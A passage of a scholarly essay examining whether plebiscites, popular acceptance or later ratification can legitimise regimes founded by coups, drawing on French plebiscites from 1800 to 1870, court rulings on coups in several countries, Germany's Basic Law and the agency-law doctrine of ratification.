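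Velley (2019), in *Une constitution trop « vivante »*, describes the constitution that the consuls produced on 13 December. Three consuls would hold office for ten years, but only the First Consul could take decisions, and the text named Bonaparte to that post. Only the government could propose laws, and the legislature could only accept or reject them. All male citizens could vote, but only to draw up lists of men suitable for office. A Senate then chose the legislators from the last of these lists. Sieyès, Ducos and the two junior consuls appointed the majority of the first Senate, and those senators chose the rest.

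The provisional government ended on 24 December, and the constitution came into force before much of the country had voted. Each man voted by signing his name for or against in a register, rather than at a meeting as in 1793. The registers lay open for several days in town halls and in the offices of notaries and magistrates. Rabnett describes how the police noted the names of men who signed against and afterwards watched and harassed them. The ballot did not specify what would happen if voters rejected the constitution, and by then Bonaparte was already governing under it.

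In February 1800 the government announced 3,011,007 votes in favour and 1,562 against.

### How Langlois found the missing votes

For well over a century, historians generally repeated the official total. Then Claude Langlois, in *Le plébiscite de l'an VIII* (1972), examined the local returns and the interior ministry's own tallies in the French National Archives and found that only about 1.55 million men had voted yes. The ministry, under Bonaparte's younger brother Lucien, had almost doubled the figure, partly by raising the totals for the departments and partly by adding a large block of votes for the army. In his subtitle, Langlois calls this a coup d'état in its own right, dated 18 Pluviôse (7 February 1800). The chronology published by Napoleon-Empire still gives the false total as the result.

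Lucien's officials were mainly hiding indifference, because hardly anyone had signed against the constitution. Velley puts the number of citizens under the new constitution at six million, so the real yes vote was about a quarter of the electorate and the published one about half. The real total was also lower than the 1.8 million of 1793, which would have embarrassed a general who claimed to have saved the Republic.

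This vote supports the sceptics better than any other French vote. Lucien's ministry chose the total, so it could have announced much the same figure if another half a million men had not voted. Bonaparte could not gain any authority from signatures that his brother's officials had invented. The fraud doesn't prove that the French opposed the new regime, though, and many had reason to welcome it after the Directory.

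Bonaparte's treatment of the constitution after the vote of 1800 gives the sceptics another argument. In December 1800 a royalist bomb in Paris nearly killed him, and he used the attack as an excuse to move against the Jacobins, the radical republicans. Article 46 of the constitution gave the government ten days to release anyone it arrested for conspiracy or hand him over to the courts. The government instead ordered the deportation of about a hundred Jacobins without trial and asked the Senate to approve. As Velley describes, the Senate replied that only it could express the people's will on matters the constitution did not cover, even though Article 46 covered this one. In 1802 the Senate also let most of the émigrés, who had fled the Revolution, come home, although Article 93 forbade this in all circumstances. If the voters of 1800 authorised anything, they authorised a text that limited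 Bonaparte's powers, and he kept the powers while ignoring the limits.

### The votes of 1802, 1804 and 1815

In May 1802 the Senate offered Bonaparte another ten years as First Consul. He wanted more, so the government asked the voters whether he should be consul for life. Officially, 3.6 million said yes. The Marquis de Lafayette, a hero of the American and French revolutions, wrote that he could not vote for such an office until public liberty had sufficient guarantees. The registers had no column for conditional answers, so his counted as a no. Within days of announcing the result, the government had the Senate rewrite much of the constitution and give Bonaparte the power to name his successor, though the question to voters had mentioned neither change.

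The Senate made Napoleon Emperor on 18 May 1804, before the popular vote was held. The vote concerned only whether the title should be hereditary in his family, so he would have remained Emperor even if the majority had voted no. Assuming an electorate of six million, the official totals for 1802 and 1804 imply turnouts of nearly 60 per cent. The true rates were probably lower, because the territory France had annexed added voters.

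In *De l'esprit de conquête et de l'usurpation* (1814), the liberal writer Benjamin Constant offered an explanation for why a man with this much power wanted signatures at all. An established despot can rely on habit, so he is content if his subjects keep quiet, but a usurper has no inherited title and needs people to say that they approve of him. Constant wrote that despotism leaves a man the right to be silent, while usurpation "condemns him to speak". On this account, a plebiscite is worse than no vote, because it makes people lie to their own consciences and so takes away the last consolation of the oppressed.

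A year later Constant was working for Napoleon, who had lost his throne in 1814 and recovered it in March 1815. Napoleon asked him to draft constitutional changes that would guarantee civil liberties and strengthen parliament. Constant agreed, hoping to limit a ruler he could not remove. Only about a fifth of voters took part in the plebiscite on the changes, and the yes vote was less than half that of 1804. Napoleon announced the result on 1 June, lost the battle of Waterloo on 18 June and abdicated four days later.

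The low turnout of 1815 is a problem for both sides. Sceptics can point out that men signed when Napoleon looked secure and stayed at home when he looked likely to fall, which suggests that they were responding to his power. But if a ruler in office could always get the result he wanted, Napoleon would have got a higher turnout in 1815, when he most needed it.

### The coup of December 1851

Louis-Napoleon, unlike his uncle, had won a real election before he broke the law. In December 1848 he became president of the Second Republic with about three-quarters of the vote. The constitution barred him from a second consecutive term. In 1851 more than 1.6 million people signed petitions to change it, and a majority of the Assembly voted for the change, but the constitution required a three-quarters majority.

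On the morning of 2 December 1851, as Huet recounts in *Le bulletin nul*, Parisians learned from posters that the president had restored universal male suffrage and would hold a plebiscite. He had also dissolved the Assembly and arrested its leading members. Troops killed civilians in the streets of Paris and put down risings in the provinces. The government imposed a state of siege, a form of martial law, on about a third of the country, and most opposition newspapers disappeared.

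The government first planned to use open registers again, with one book for acceptance and another for refusal. The army voted this way. Two days later the government changed the civilian vote to a secret ballot, after advisers including the prefect of police warned that such obvious pressure would have a disastrous effect on opinion. The change made refusal safer, though the secrecy was poor. Officials distributed printed yes ballots, while no ballots were scarce. French polling stations had no voting booths until 1913. An illiterate man who wanted to vote no had to find someone to write the word for him.

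Surprisingly, soldiers and sailors voted no more often than the country as a whole, even though they signed open registers. The no vote was 11 per cent among soldiers and 24 per cent among sailors, compared with 8 per cent nationally. Some of those who voted no may have known their officers well enough to judge the risk. The government then burned the registers, on the ground that Louis-Napoleon did not want to know who his opponents were.

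Nationally, almost 7.5 million men voted yes, and over 80 per cent of registered voters took part. That turnout is close to the 84 per cent that *At the Limits of Citizenship* (Crook and Crook, 2021) gives for the parliamentary elections of 1848. Historians have found little outright fraud in the 1851 count, so the sceptics' case rests on the conditions and terms of the vote. The voters gave Louis-Napoleon the power to write a constitution based on five short principles he had announced on the day of the coup. He passed the work to a commission that included the jurists Raymond-Théodore Troplong and Jacques-André Mesnard (*Les élections législatives sous le Second Empire*, in the magazine *Napoléon III*, 2022). Louis-Napoleon promulgated the finished constitution on 14 January 1852 without another vote.

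On 31 December Louis-Napoleon announced that more than seven million votes had absolved him, and that he had left legality only to return to right. Madison had made a very similar claim, that the people's approval would blot out earlier irregularities, but he made it before the vote, about a draft that the voters could still reject.

### The votes of 1852 and 1870

By the next plebiscite, in November 1852, special commissions had judged tens of thousands of the coup's opponents without ordinary trials and sent thousands of them to Algeria. In the plebiscite, 7.8 million voters supported restoring the Empire. The number of no votes fell by more than half, and fell most steeply in cities where the government had done badly the year before. In Toulouse, officials cut the electoral roll from 28,411 names to 24,602, and the no vote fell from 6,000 to 1,241. Some removals were legitimate, because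 the lists still included dead men and convicts. But the Paris roll shrank by almost a quarter in one year, probably more than such removals could explain.

Louis-Napoleon, now Napoleon III, relaxed his rule in the 1860s. In May 1870 he asked voters to approve the liberal reforms of the past decade, together with a new constitutional text that kept his dynasty on the throne. A republican who liked the reforms could not vote for them without also voting for the Empire. The opposition could campaign fairly openly by then, and over 1.5 million men voted no. Paris and several other large cities voted against him. But yes won nationally by more than four to one, and ministers took the result as a new foundation for the regime.

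The Empire fell four months later. Napoleon III declared war on Prussia in July and surrendered with his army at Sedan on 2 September. On 4 September a Parisian crowd invaded the legislature and republican deputies proclaimed a republic. Almost nobody fought to save the Emperor, though more than seven million voters had endorsed him in May.

This ending is weaker evidence than it seems for the sceptics' view that the May vote measured the regime's strength and that support vanished when that strength did. Voters in May had no reason to expect a lost war, and someone may sincerely support a government in peacetime and abandon it after a catastrophe. The crowd in Paris also came from a city that had voted no. The collapse does show that a large yes vote did not make people feel obliged to defend the regime.

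### Was the support sincere?

Louis-Napoleon's enemies disagreed about whether the French had meant their votes. Hugo thought that Bonaparte had violated each man's conscience to steal his vote. He believed that a ballot is valid only if people vote freely, know what they are voting on, and have their votes counted honestly, and that the 1851 vote met none of these conditions. He was too harsh about the count, but his other two objections are hard to dispute, because the press was closed and the provinces were under arms.

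The novelist George Sand, also a republican, disagreed with him about the voters. In May 1852 she wrote to the Italian nationalist Giuseppe Mazzini that there had been much terror and slander, but that the people would have voted the same way without them. They had chosen this president by a great majority in 1848 and were proud of it. She thought workmen and peasants were flattered to feel that they now made the emperors.

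Karl Marx also accepted that most peasants had voted willingly, and explained why in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852). In his account, French smallholders lived apart from one another on tiny plots, each producing most of what his family needed. They shared interests but had no organisation to pursue them. Since they could not represent themselves, they wanted a master who would protect them. A yes vote from such people would be sincere, but it would reflect their weakness more than any judgement about the constitution.

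The voting pattern does not fit Marx's explanation very well. Louis-Napoleon's strongest support came from the countryside of the north and east, where literacy was high and agriculture fairly modern. Areas of small peasant property, if anything, supported him somewhat less. Department-level results don't show how individual smallholders voted, but they make it hard to attribute the outcome to the isolation of a single class.

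If Sand was right, Hugo's stagecoach is a poor comparison, because most voters already supported Louis-Napoleon. But her argument proves only that he could have won a free vote. He used soldiers instead of holding one, and that still denied his opponents the chance to persuade anybody.

### The claim to a direct mandate

Bonapartists defended the count and also argued that a ruler chosen directly by the whole people had a better title than any assembly. The Bonapartist journalist Adolphe Granier de Cassagnac wrote that an honestly conducted appeal to the people had given the coup a dazzling legitimacy. The constitution of 1852 put this idea into law by making the president responsible to the French people and giving him the right to appeal to them whenever he chose.

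Marx disliked the theory but understood its attraction. French votes were split among 750 deputies, each of whom stood for a party or a district, while the president alone had the nation's votes. Marx wrote that this gave the president a kind of divine right against the Assembly, as president "by the grace of the people".

The Assembly had also made itself easy to attack. In May 1850 it had passed a law that took the vote from about 30 per cent of electors, most of them poor. Louis-Napoleon abolished that law on the day of the coup. A labourer who had lost his vote in 1850 and recovered it in December 1851 could reasonably doubt that the deputies had represented him better than the president did. Bonapartists could add, much as the Federalists had about Rhode Island, that a minority of deputies had used the three-quarters rule to block a constitutional change that most of the Assembly wanted.

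The theory fails instead because the people to whom Louis-Napoleon was responsible had no way to call a vote on him, propose a different question or put up a rival. Only he could call a vote, and he did so three times in nineteen years, on questions that he or his ministers had written. An assembly has to face its voters at fixed dates, whether or not it expects to win. Without a similar requirement, only the ruler can decide whether to put a direct mandate to a new vote.

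### Participation under pressure

Historians such as Crook object to the view that these votes only displayed power. In *Elections in the French Revolution*, Crook argues that frequent voting in the revolutionary assemblies gave millions of men their first experience of politics, even without declared candidates or recognised parties. He sees real participation in the Napoleonic plebiscites too. Mayors and local notables had to bring men in to sign, expected some favour from the government in return, and had more success in some places than in others. *Abstention Rate in Napoleonic Plebiscites*, from Liberty, Equality, Fraternity, shows the same unevenness, with support strongest in the east and centre and weakest in the west, the old home of royalist rebellion. Officials who had invented all the figures would probably not have produced such a plausible regional pattern.

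Voters also responded differently to different questions. In 1851 many royalists in the west accepted a coup that they thought was aimed at the republicans. A year later, when asked whether to put a Bonaparte on the throne, many of them stayed at home. In the canton of Cholet, the yes vote fell from 4,015 to 2,538. The yes vote fell in about a third of the country's departments, although the government had spent the year between the votes breaking the opposition.

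Some groups gained something from the government between votes. In 1851 many Protestants in the south withheld their support because they feared that the coup would bring a Catholic reaction. In the mostly Protestant cantons of three southern departments, yes led no by only 20 per cent of registered voters. In March 1852 the government issued a decree favourable to the Protestant churches, and in November the lead in the same cantons was 65 per cent. Pressure probably accounts for part of this change, since support also rose in neighbouring Catholic cantons, though the rise there was only about 11 points.

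Martial law also seems to have mattered less than Hugo supposed. In departments where nobody had rebelled in December 1851, Louis-Napoleon's lead was 68 per cent of registered voters under a state of siege and 69 per cent without one. The comparison is limited because departments outside the state of siege also had zealous prefects and a silenced press. But if soldiers had produced the majority, it should have been larger where they were in charge.

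Some evidence suggests that voting under an undemocratic regime can later make people harder to rule. Degrave, Lopez-Peceño and Rozenas (2024) studied French local elections between 1830 and 1848, when the share of men who could vote varied between communes. People in communes with wider suffrage later showed more interest in public affairs, more capacity to organise and more opposition to autocracy. Voters in those elections chose between neighbours for a council seat, so they probably learned more than they would have from occasionally signing a register.

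Some voters used a yes-or-no ballot to say more than yes or no. Crook's *Protest Voting* (2015) traces the French habit of writing comments on plebiscite ballots back to the Revolution. In 1852 a royalist near Marseille wrote, in poor spelling, that he wanted no emperor and wished the Bourbon claimant long life. A voter in the Alps wrote yes and asked God to forgive him for having once been a red. Huet treats the spoiled ballots of Paris as a form of resistance in their own right. Under the rules, any ballot with a comment on it was void, but in 1851 some polling stations voided only those with hostile comments and counted the friendly ones as yes votes.

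## The view that acceptance matters and the vote does not

Victor Hugo and the Bonapartists disagreed about whether the vote of December 1851 was free, but both sides assumed that Louis-Napoleon's right to govern depended on the vote. Other writers think that authority comes from acceptance, which can follow a fair vote, a rigged vote or no vote, and that a vote is at most evidence of acceptance.

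### Hume on consent and time

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), attacked the theory that people owe obedience to a government because they or their ancestors agreed to it. He called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government, but thought that hardly any government had it, since almost all those on record had begun in usurpation or conquest.

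Hume's British readers would have thought of the Revolution of 1688, after which a specially elected Convention gave the throne of James II to William and Mary. He replied that a majority of seven hundred men had settled the matter for nearly ten million people. He didn't doubt that most of the ten million were content. But nobody had left the choice to them, and the new government punished anyone who refused to submit.

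Hume thought that people at first obey a new government out of fear and necessity. Over time they grow used to it and come to regard a family they once considered usurpers as their lawful rulers. They then consent, but only because they believe long possession of power has already given the family a title. Henry IV and Henry VII of England seem to have understood this. Their only real title was election by Parliament, yet neither would acknowledge it, for fear of weakening his authority. A king who says he rules by election invites people to ask whether another election could remove him.

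Hume argued that people have a duty to obey government because society could not survive without it, not because they consented to it. He compared a ruler's title to power with a title to property. Anyone who traces the ownership of a house or a field back far enough will find fraud or injustice, but we don't evict the present owner for that reason. The comparison is a good argument for leaving old settlements alone, but it gives much less support to a general who seized power last spring, because the people he dispossessed are still alive and asking for their property back.

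Hume also gave reasons to distrust obedience as evidence of consent. He imagined a usurper who rules for ten or twelve years with garrisons so well disciplined that nobody even murmurs against him. When the lawful prince returns with a foreign army, the people greet him with joy, which shows that their silence under the usurper was not consent. Hume argued that a poor artisan does not consent by staying in a country either, if he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. He compared the artisan to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

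He aimed these examples at theories of tacit consent, but they are just as much a problem for anyone who replaces consent with acceptance, because during those ten or twelve years the usurper's subjects behaved exactly like people who had accepted him.

### Kelsen's basic norm

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen turned a similar idea into a theory of legal validity. In his *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), the chain of validity that Kay traces from a city ordinance up to the constitution ends in a "basic norm" that nobody enacted. Lawyers presuppose this norm when they treat a system as law. For a modern state, it amounts to the rule that people ought to behave as the first constitution prescribes.

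A successful revolution replaces the basic norm, whether or not anyone votes on it. Suppose a group of men try to replace a monarchy with a republic. If people by and large begin to behave as the new order requires, lawyers will presuppose a new basic norm and treat the republic's decrees as law. If the attempt fails, lawyers will judge the men as traitors under the old law.

Kelsen denied that power alone creates law. He called the effectiveness of a legal order "a condition, not the reason" of its rules' validity, and he held that a bandit's demand for cash is not binding, even if the bandit can enforce it, because he has no authorisation. This reasoning applies to Hugo's brigand, who robs one stagecoach inside a country with its own laws. It is less clear whether it applies to a brigand who takes over the whole country, since lawyers may then presuppose a norm that authorises him.

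Kelsen was describing what lawyers assume when they call an effective order law. After several twentieth-century coups, though, judges misread him as telling them to support whoever had won.

### Pakistan in 1958 and 1972

On 7 October 1958 President Iskandar Mirza of Pakistan annulled the constitution, dissolved the assemblies and declared martial law. Mahmud (1994), in *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason*, thinks Mirza's real purpose was to prevent the general election due the following February. The Supreme Court considered whether the coup was lawful in *State v Dosso*, a group of criminal appeals. High courts had struck down parts of a colonial regulation for the tribal areas for violating constitutional rights, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether those rulings still stood after the constitution was annulled.

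Chief Justice Muhammad Munir, citing Kelsen, held that a revolution creates law if the new rulers can "successfully require the inhabitants of the country to conform". Under this test, obedience out of fear counted as much as willing obedience, and a vote could add nothing. Munir found that the coup, then twenty days old, had already succeeded. On the night of the ruling, the army commander, General Ayub Khan, removed Mirza and took his place.

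When Ayub gave up power in March 1969, the constitution he had given Pakistan in 1962 required the Speaker of the National Assembly to act as president until an election within ninety days. General Yahya Khan instead declared martial law and abrogated the constitution. Asma Jilani challenged her father's detention under a martial law regulation in the case that overturned *Dosso*.

In April 1972 the Supreme Court of Pakistan held in the *Asma Jilani Case* that Munir had misapplied Kelsen, who had never meant to lay down a rule for judges. The judges also objected that Munir had treated any unopposed abrupt change, however temporary, as a revolution. Justice Yaqub Ali wrote that a usurper who controls the means of coercion may have the people and the courts "silenced temporarily", but that his orders remain illegal. A constitution had to embody the will of the people, which they usually express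 through chosen representatives, so obedience from fear could not make one valid. Yaqub Ali looked for popular will in an elected assembly and did not suggest that Yahya could have repaired the defect with a plebiscite.

Yahya had been out of office for four months by then, so the judges could condemn him at little risk. Five years later, the same court upheld General Zia ul-Haq's coup on the ground of necessity while he was still in power. Mahmud surveyed cases of this kind in former colonies with common-law courts and found that judges had validated all but one of the usurpers who were still in power. The judges often relied on sworn statements from the usurper's own officials.

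### Grenada and Lesotho

Maurice Bishop took power in Grenada in a 1979 coup and suspended the constitution. In October 1983 soldiers killed him and several of his ministers, and a US-led invasion removed the military government that followed. The people accused of the murders argued in *Mitchell v Director of Public Prosecutions* that the court had no power to try them, because Bishop's revolutionary government had created it unconstitutionally.

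On appeal, the court's president, Haynes, set four conditions that a revolutionary government must meet to become lawful. It must be firmly established, with no rival. The people must generally obey it. Their obedience must come from acceptance and support, not from "mere tacit submission to coercion or fear of force". Finally, the government must not appear oppressive and undemocratic. Haynes added that the people could give their approval at the start or later, and that a majority at a general election or a referendum could prove it. A vote is therefore important evidence of approval, though people may also approve without one.

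Haynes found too little proof that Bishop had met these conditions. The murder trial could still go ahead, because Grenada needed a court and had no other. His colleague Liverpool concluded from the same four and a half years that Bishop's government had become lawful. McIntosh (1986), in *Legitimacy, Validity and the Doctrine of Necessity*, thinks that Sir Archibald Nedd, who had heard the challenge first, equivocated on the point. Judges who asked whether people had really accepted the regime disagreed, even after it had fallen.

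In 1988 Lesotho's Chief Justice, Cullinan, avoided this difficulty by dropping the requirement that obedience be willing. He reasoned that if people acquiesced reluctantly, a court should expect a longer period of obedience before recognising the new government, but should recognise it in the end. He recognised the government that had come to power in a 1986 coup, and noted that crowds had celebrated in the streets. Another coup overthrew that government in 1990, and Lesotho's courts recognised its successor too.

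### Fiji in 2001

In May 2000 armed men led by George Speight stormed Fiji's parliament and took the prime minister hostage. The military commander, Frank Bainimarama, restored order but also declared the 1997 constitution abrogated and installed an interim civilian government. Chandrika Prasad, a private citizen, asked the courts to declare that the constitution was still in force. The interim government defended its legality and promised to do its best to restore constitutional rule if it lost.

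In *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001), the Court of Appeal of Fiji required the interim government to prove, to a high standard, that it had no rival and that people obeyed it out of acceptance and support rather than fear of force. The judges called elections "powerful evidence" and thought that a regime that gave people no vote was less likely to prove acquiescence. They also considered time in office, and the interim government had been in office for only about seven months.

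The judgment is most useful for its treatment of everyday obedience. The interim government argued that the administration was working normally. The judges answered that tax and land-title officials had kept working because most of the ordinary law hadn't changed, so their work was little evidence of what people thought of the new rulers. Almost all the government's witnesses held official positions, while Prasad's lawyers filed five volumes of statements from trade unions, religious bodies and civic groups. Several witnesses described how emergency regulations prevented public protest. Millis Beddoes said the authorities had held and questioned him for two and a half hours because he had asked people to stay at home for a day to show they didn't accept the regime.

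People's silence is weak evidence that they accept a government that forbids them to object. The court also ruled that a rival government need not have soldiers. The elected government was willing to return to office, and one of its members swore that it still had the support of at least 44 of the 71 members of the lower house. The judges declared that the 1997 constitution had remained the supreme law throughout.

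IACL-AIDC Blog's *Landmark and Limitations* (2019) calls the case a landmark in the law on coups. Its effect depended on a government that was willing to obey a ruling against it. Bainimarama took power himself in 2006, and in April 2009 the Court of Appeal ruled that his government was unlawful too. The next day the president abrogated the constitution and dismissed the judges.

### A show of hands in the Philippines

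The Philippine Supreme Court faced a regime that claimed both a popular vote and general obedience. President Ferdinand Marcos had declared martial law in September 1972, while an elected convention was writing a new constitution. The convention approved its text on 30 November. The existing 1935 constitution required a majority at an election for any amendment and allowed only citizens aged 21 or over to vote.

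Marcos called a plebiscite on the constitution for January 1973, then postponed it and put the constitution to new citizens' assemblies instead. These met in neighbourhoods across the country from 10 to 15 January. Anyone aged 15 or over could take part, and many assemblies voted by show of hands. The questions included whether people still wanted a plebiscite. On 17 January Marcos proclaimed the constitution ratified, by 14,976,561 votes to 743,869. He added that more than 14 million people had seen no need for a plebiscite.

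A show of hands under martial law lets the organisers see who refuses. Rhode Island's freemen also voted publicly in 1788, but the state's governing party was not pressing them to vote yes.

Opponents of Marcos challenged the proclamation. After five days of argument, ten justices each filed an opinion, and Chief Justice Roberto Concepcion counted their votes on each question at the end of the Philippine Supreme Court's *Josue Javellana versus The Executive Secretary* (1973):

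| Question | How the ten justices divided |
|---|---|
| Had voters validly ratified the constitution under the 1935 rules? | Six said no. Three found substantial compliance. One thought the process fell short of the rules but that the people had accepted the result. |
| Had the people accepted it anyway? | Four said yes. Two said that free expression was impossible under martial law. Four would not say. |
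| Should the court dismiss the petitions? | Six said yes and four said no. |

Justices Makalintal and Castro decided the outcome. They agreed that the constitution had not been validly ratified, and said that with the press restricted they could not know whether the people had accepted it. But they thought that whether a constitution was in effect depended on considerations beyond a judge's competence, so they voted to dismiss. The judgment ended with the statement that there was "no further judicial obstacle" to treating the new constitution as in force.

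jur.ph's *Javellana vs. Executive Secretary*, a digest of the case, attributes the dismissal partly to substantial compliance and public acquiescence, but neither finding had a majority. The court did not establish that the people had approved the constitution or that they had accepted it. Marcos was in control, and that was enough for him to win.

The case also poses a difficulty for Mahmud's recommendation that courts treat the validity of a coup as a political question and refuse to rule on it. He hopes this would deny usurpers the courts' approval, but Marcos benefited from a court's refusal to decide much as he would have from its approval.

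### The French referendum of 1962

A decade earlier, the French Constitutional Council had also declined to review a disputed ratification, but for a different reason. President Charles de Gaulle wanted voters to elect the president directly, instead of an electoral college made up mainly of local councillors. Article 89 of the constitution required both chambers of parliament to agree to an amendment before any referendum, and the Senate opposed the change. De Gaulle called a referendum without parliament's agreement under Article 11, which allowed referendums on bills about the organisation of the public authorities. The National Assembly brought down his government in protest, and he dissolved the Assembly.

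On 28 October 1962 about 62 per cent of voters voted yes. The Senate's president, Gaston Monnerville, then asked the Constitutional Council to strike the law down. Its members had privately advised against the procedure before the vote, but on 6 November they ruled that they had no jurisdiction over a law the people had adopted by referendum, because such a law was the direct expression of national sovereignty.

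Makalintal and Castro declined to intervene because they could not tell what Filipinos thought, whereas the French Council declined because it believed the voters had decided the matter. The Council's reasoning is closer to Madison's claim that popular approval excuses irregularities than to anything in Hume. It had better grounds for its belief than the Philippine court had, because opposition parties and newspapers had campaigned against de Gaulle and almost eight million people had voted no.

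The ruling did not answer the legal objection, and later practice did more to end the dispute. François Mitterrand, one of de Gaulle's fiercest critics, published a book in 1964 describing de Gaulle's rule as a permanent coup d'état. He then stood in the direct presidential election of 1965 and won the presidency in another in 1981. In 1988 he said that established practice, approved by the people, had made Article 11 one way to amend the constitution. An opponent's conduct is better evidence of acceptance than a supporter's vote, particularly when the opponent is free to keep objecting.

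### Germany's Basic Law

The strongest example of authority without a popular vote is Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. In July 1948 the American, British and French military governors told the heads of the West German states to convene an assembly to draft a constitution. The governors proposed a referendum on the draft in each state. The state leaders objected because they did not want a permanent constitution to legitimize the country's division. They asked instead for a provisional "basic law", to be approved by the state parliaments.

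The elected state parliaments chose the 65 voting members of a Parliamentary Council, which adopted the Basic Law in May 1949 by 53 votes to 12. The military governors then approved it with reservations. Ten of the eleven state parliaments ratified it. Bavaria's voted against it by 101 to 63, but agreed that it would bind Bavaria if two-thirds of the states accepted it. West Germans never voted on the Basic Law themselves, although according to its preamble the German people had adopted it by virtue of their constituent power.

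Some German scholars say the Basic Law has a birth defect (*Geburtsmakel*) because the occupying powers ordered the text and kept a veto over it, voters had no direct say, and Germans in the Soviet zone had no say at all. The drafters partly admitted the problem in Article 146, which provided that the Basic Law would lapse when a constitution adopted by the German people "in free decision" took effect.

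Acceptance of the Basic Law came slowly. In the survey for Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba's *The Civic Culture* (1963), only 7 per cent of West Germans named their political institutions as something they were proud of, compared with 85 per cent of Americans. But from 1949 West Germans could vote governments out, criticise the constitution in print and, from 1951, take the state to a constitutional court. In 1979, the Basic Law's thirtieth anniversary, the political scientist Dolf Sternberger wrote about a "constitutional patriotism" that had grown up around it.

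At reunification, Germans had to decide whether the defect still mattered. East Germany could accede to the existing Basic Law under Article 23, or the two states could write a new constitution and put it to the people under Article 146. In March 1990 the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued for the second course, because he wanted citizens to found the united state by their own decision. Others, including the constitutional lawyer Josef Isensee, thought Germany needed no new constitution. Defenders of accession could point to forty years of free elections in the West and to East Germany's free election that March, in which the alliance that favoured rapid accession won 48 per cent of the vote. In August the East German parliament voted for accession by 294 to 62.

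The critics' best answer is that voters in an election choose who governs under a constitution, and someone may vote in every election while wishing for different rules. This is true of any single election, but it is less convincing when applied to forty years in which parties were free to propose a new constitution and voters showed little interest in one. That freedom had limits, since the Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956, but most proposals for changing the Basic Law were well within those limits.

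Germans accept the Basic Law although they have never held the vote that Article 146 still mentions. The article survived reunification with new wording, and a parliamentary commission later declined to recommend a referendum. Some lawyers regard the article as obsolete, while others read it as a standing right of the people to replace the Basic Law. In 2009 the Constitutional Court gave it some practical importance by indicating that only a decision of the people could take Germany into a European federal state.

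### Can the view tell acceptance from submission?

If acceptance requires only obedience, it does not show that people ought to follow a regime's laws. Munir's test in *Dosso* does not distinguish a contented population from a terrified one, and neither does Cullinan's, which only requires the obedience to last longer. On Hart's account, which Kay follows on legality, officials must accept the common rule, but ordinary citizens need only obey, from whatever motive. This explains why a lawyer can say that a tyranny has laws, but it gives the tyrant's subjects no reason to think they ought to follow them.

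Haynes and the Fijian judges wanted willing obedience, which comes much closer to authority. But someone then has to find out whether the obedience is willing, and people hide their opposition when showing it could harm them. The useful evidence comes from situations in which people can refuse at little risk. The tests are whether citizens sue the government and it obeys when it loses, whether its opponents compete for office under its rules when they could safely boycott them, and whether people keep to the constitution once the soldiers have gone. West Germany passes these tests, and so does France after 1962. The Philippine constitution of 1973 does badly on the last. In 1986, weeks after a popular uprising drove Marcos out, his successor Corazon Aquino replaced it with a provisional one, and voters approved a permanent replacement the following year.

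These tests work only if the courts, the press and the opposition can act against the government. A vote on the founding would need much the same conditions to be informative. So even on this view, people must be free to reject the regime, though they need not vote on its founding. A ruler who avoids free elections because he expects to lose them cannot claim that his subjects have accepted him.

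Habit poses a harder problem, because it can produce acceptance that is neither fearful nor considered. Hume observed that most people don't ask where their duty to obey comes from, just as they don't ask what causes gravity. Someone who grew up under a regime and never imagined another may obey it sincerely and would pass any test for hidden fear. Hume would count that as enough, since the regime keeps the peace and its subjects think it lawful. Anyone who believes that authority requires a judgement by the people it binds will want to know what those people would say if offered an alternative.

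## The view that a vote can authorise the future but not the past

On the fourth view, a free vote can give authority to a regime that began badly, but only from the day of the vote. Private law has long dealt with a smaller version of this problem, when one person makes a deal in another's name without permission.

### The nephew and the horse

Suppose a man sells his aunt's horse on Monday, in her name but without asking her, and she approves the sale on Friday. Lawyers call the man an agent, the aunt his principal and her approval a ratification. The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes summaries of American case law, defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorised all along. The sale therefore counts as the aunt's from Monday. Because ratification in private law applies retroactively,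 Madison's claim that approval could blot out earlier errors begins to look like ordinary law.

But the law sets conditions. The nephew must have acted, or claimed to act, for his aunt. If he had sold the horse as his own, she would have nothing to ratify. A founder who says he is acting for the people passes this test, but a conqueror who annexes a province for his own king does not. The aunt must have legal capacity, which a small child lacks, and nobody may force her to approve the sale. She must also know what she is approving. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for American juries, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" from someone who knows all the relevant events.

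DeMott, in *Ratification*, adds that the approval has to be specific. She was the chief drafter of the Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, the Restatement (Third) of Agency. She describes a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money, but the court held that keeping it did not clearly show that he had. Similarly, people who use a usurper's courts and draw his pensions may be making the best of a situation they never approved.

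Other conditions protect outsiders. The aunt can't accept the price while disowning the lie her nephew told about the horse's age. She has to act in time, and in the United States the buyer may withdraw before she decides. If she sold the horse to a neighbour on Wednesday, before she heard about Monday's sale, her approval on Friday can't take the horse away from the neighbour.

The most important difference from Madison's claim concerns wrongs. DeMott notes that in the United States outsiders are almost always the ones who rely on ratification, often to make an employer pay for harm that an employee has done. An employer who ratifies a wrong becomes liable to the victim, and the employee remains liable too. By this reasoning, if the French really had adopted the coup of 1851 as their own act, the families of those shot by soldiers in Paris would have had a claim against France as well as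 against Louis-Napoleon.

Ratification normally does end the principal's own complaint against the agent, which is closer to what Louis-Napoleon meant when he said the voters had absolved him. But the Restatement makes an exception for a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss. In its example, an agent lends out his principal's money without permission and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal claims in the bankruptcy to recover what he can, and may still sue the agent. Many Frenchmen who voted yes in 1851 may have been in the same position, since they feared that a no would bring civil war. French and Belgian law go further and let any principal ratify a deal while expressly reserving his claims against the agent, a choice Louis-Napoleon's ballot did not offer.

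### The wine merchant and the hotel

In January 1866 the promoters of a hotel company in Gravesend, Kent, bought wine from a merchant named Kelner on behalf of the company, which did not yet exist because they had not registered it. Once registered, the company ratified the purchase, but it collapsed after the wine was gone and before anyone had paid for it. Kelner sued the promoters, who argued that the ratification had transferred the debt to the company.

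In *Kelner v Baxter* the Court of Common Pleas held that nobody can be the agent of a company that does not yet exist, so the January contract bound only the promoters. The company could take on the debt after registration, but only through a new contract with Kelner, which would take effect from the date it was made.

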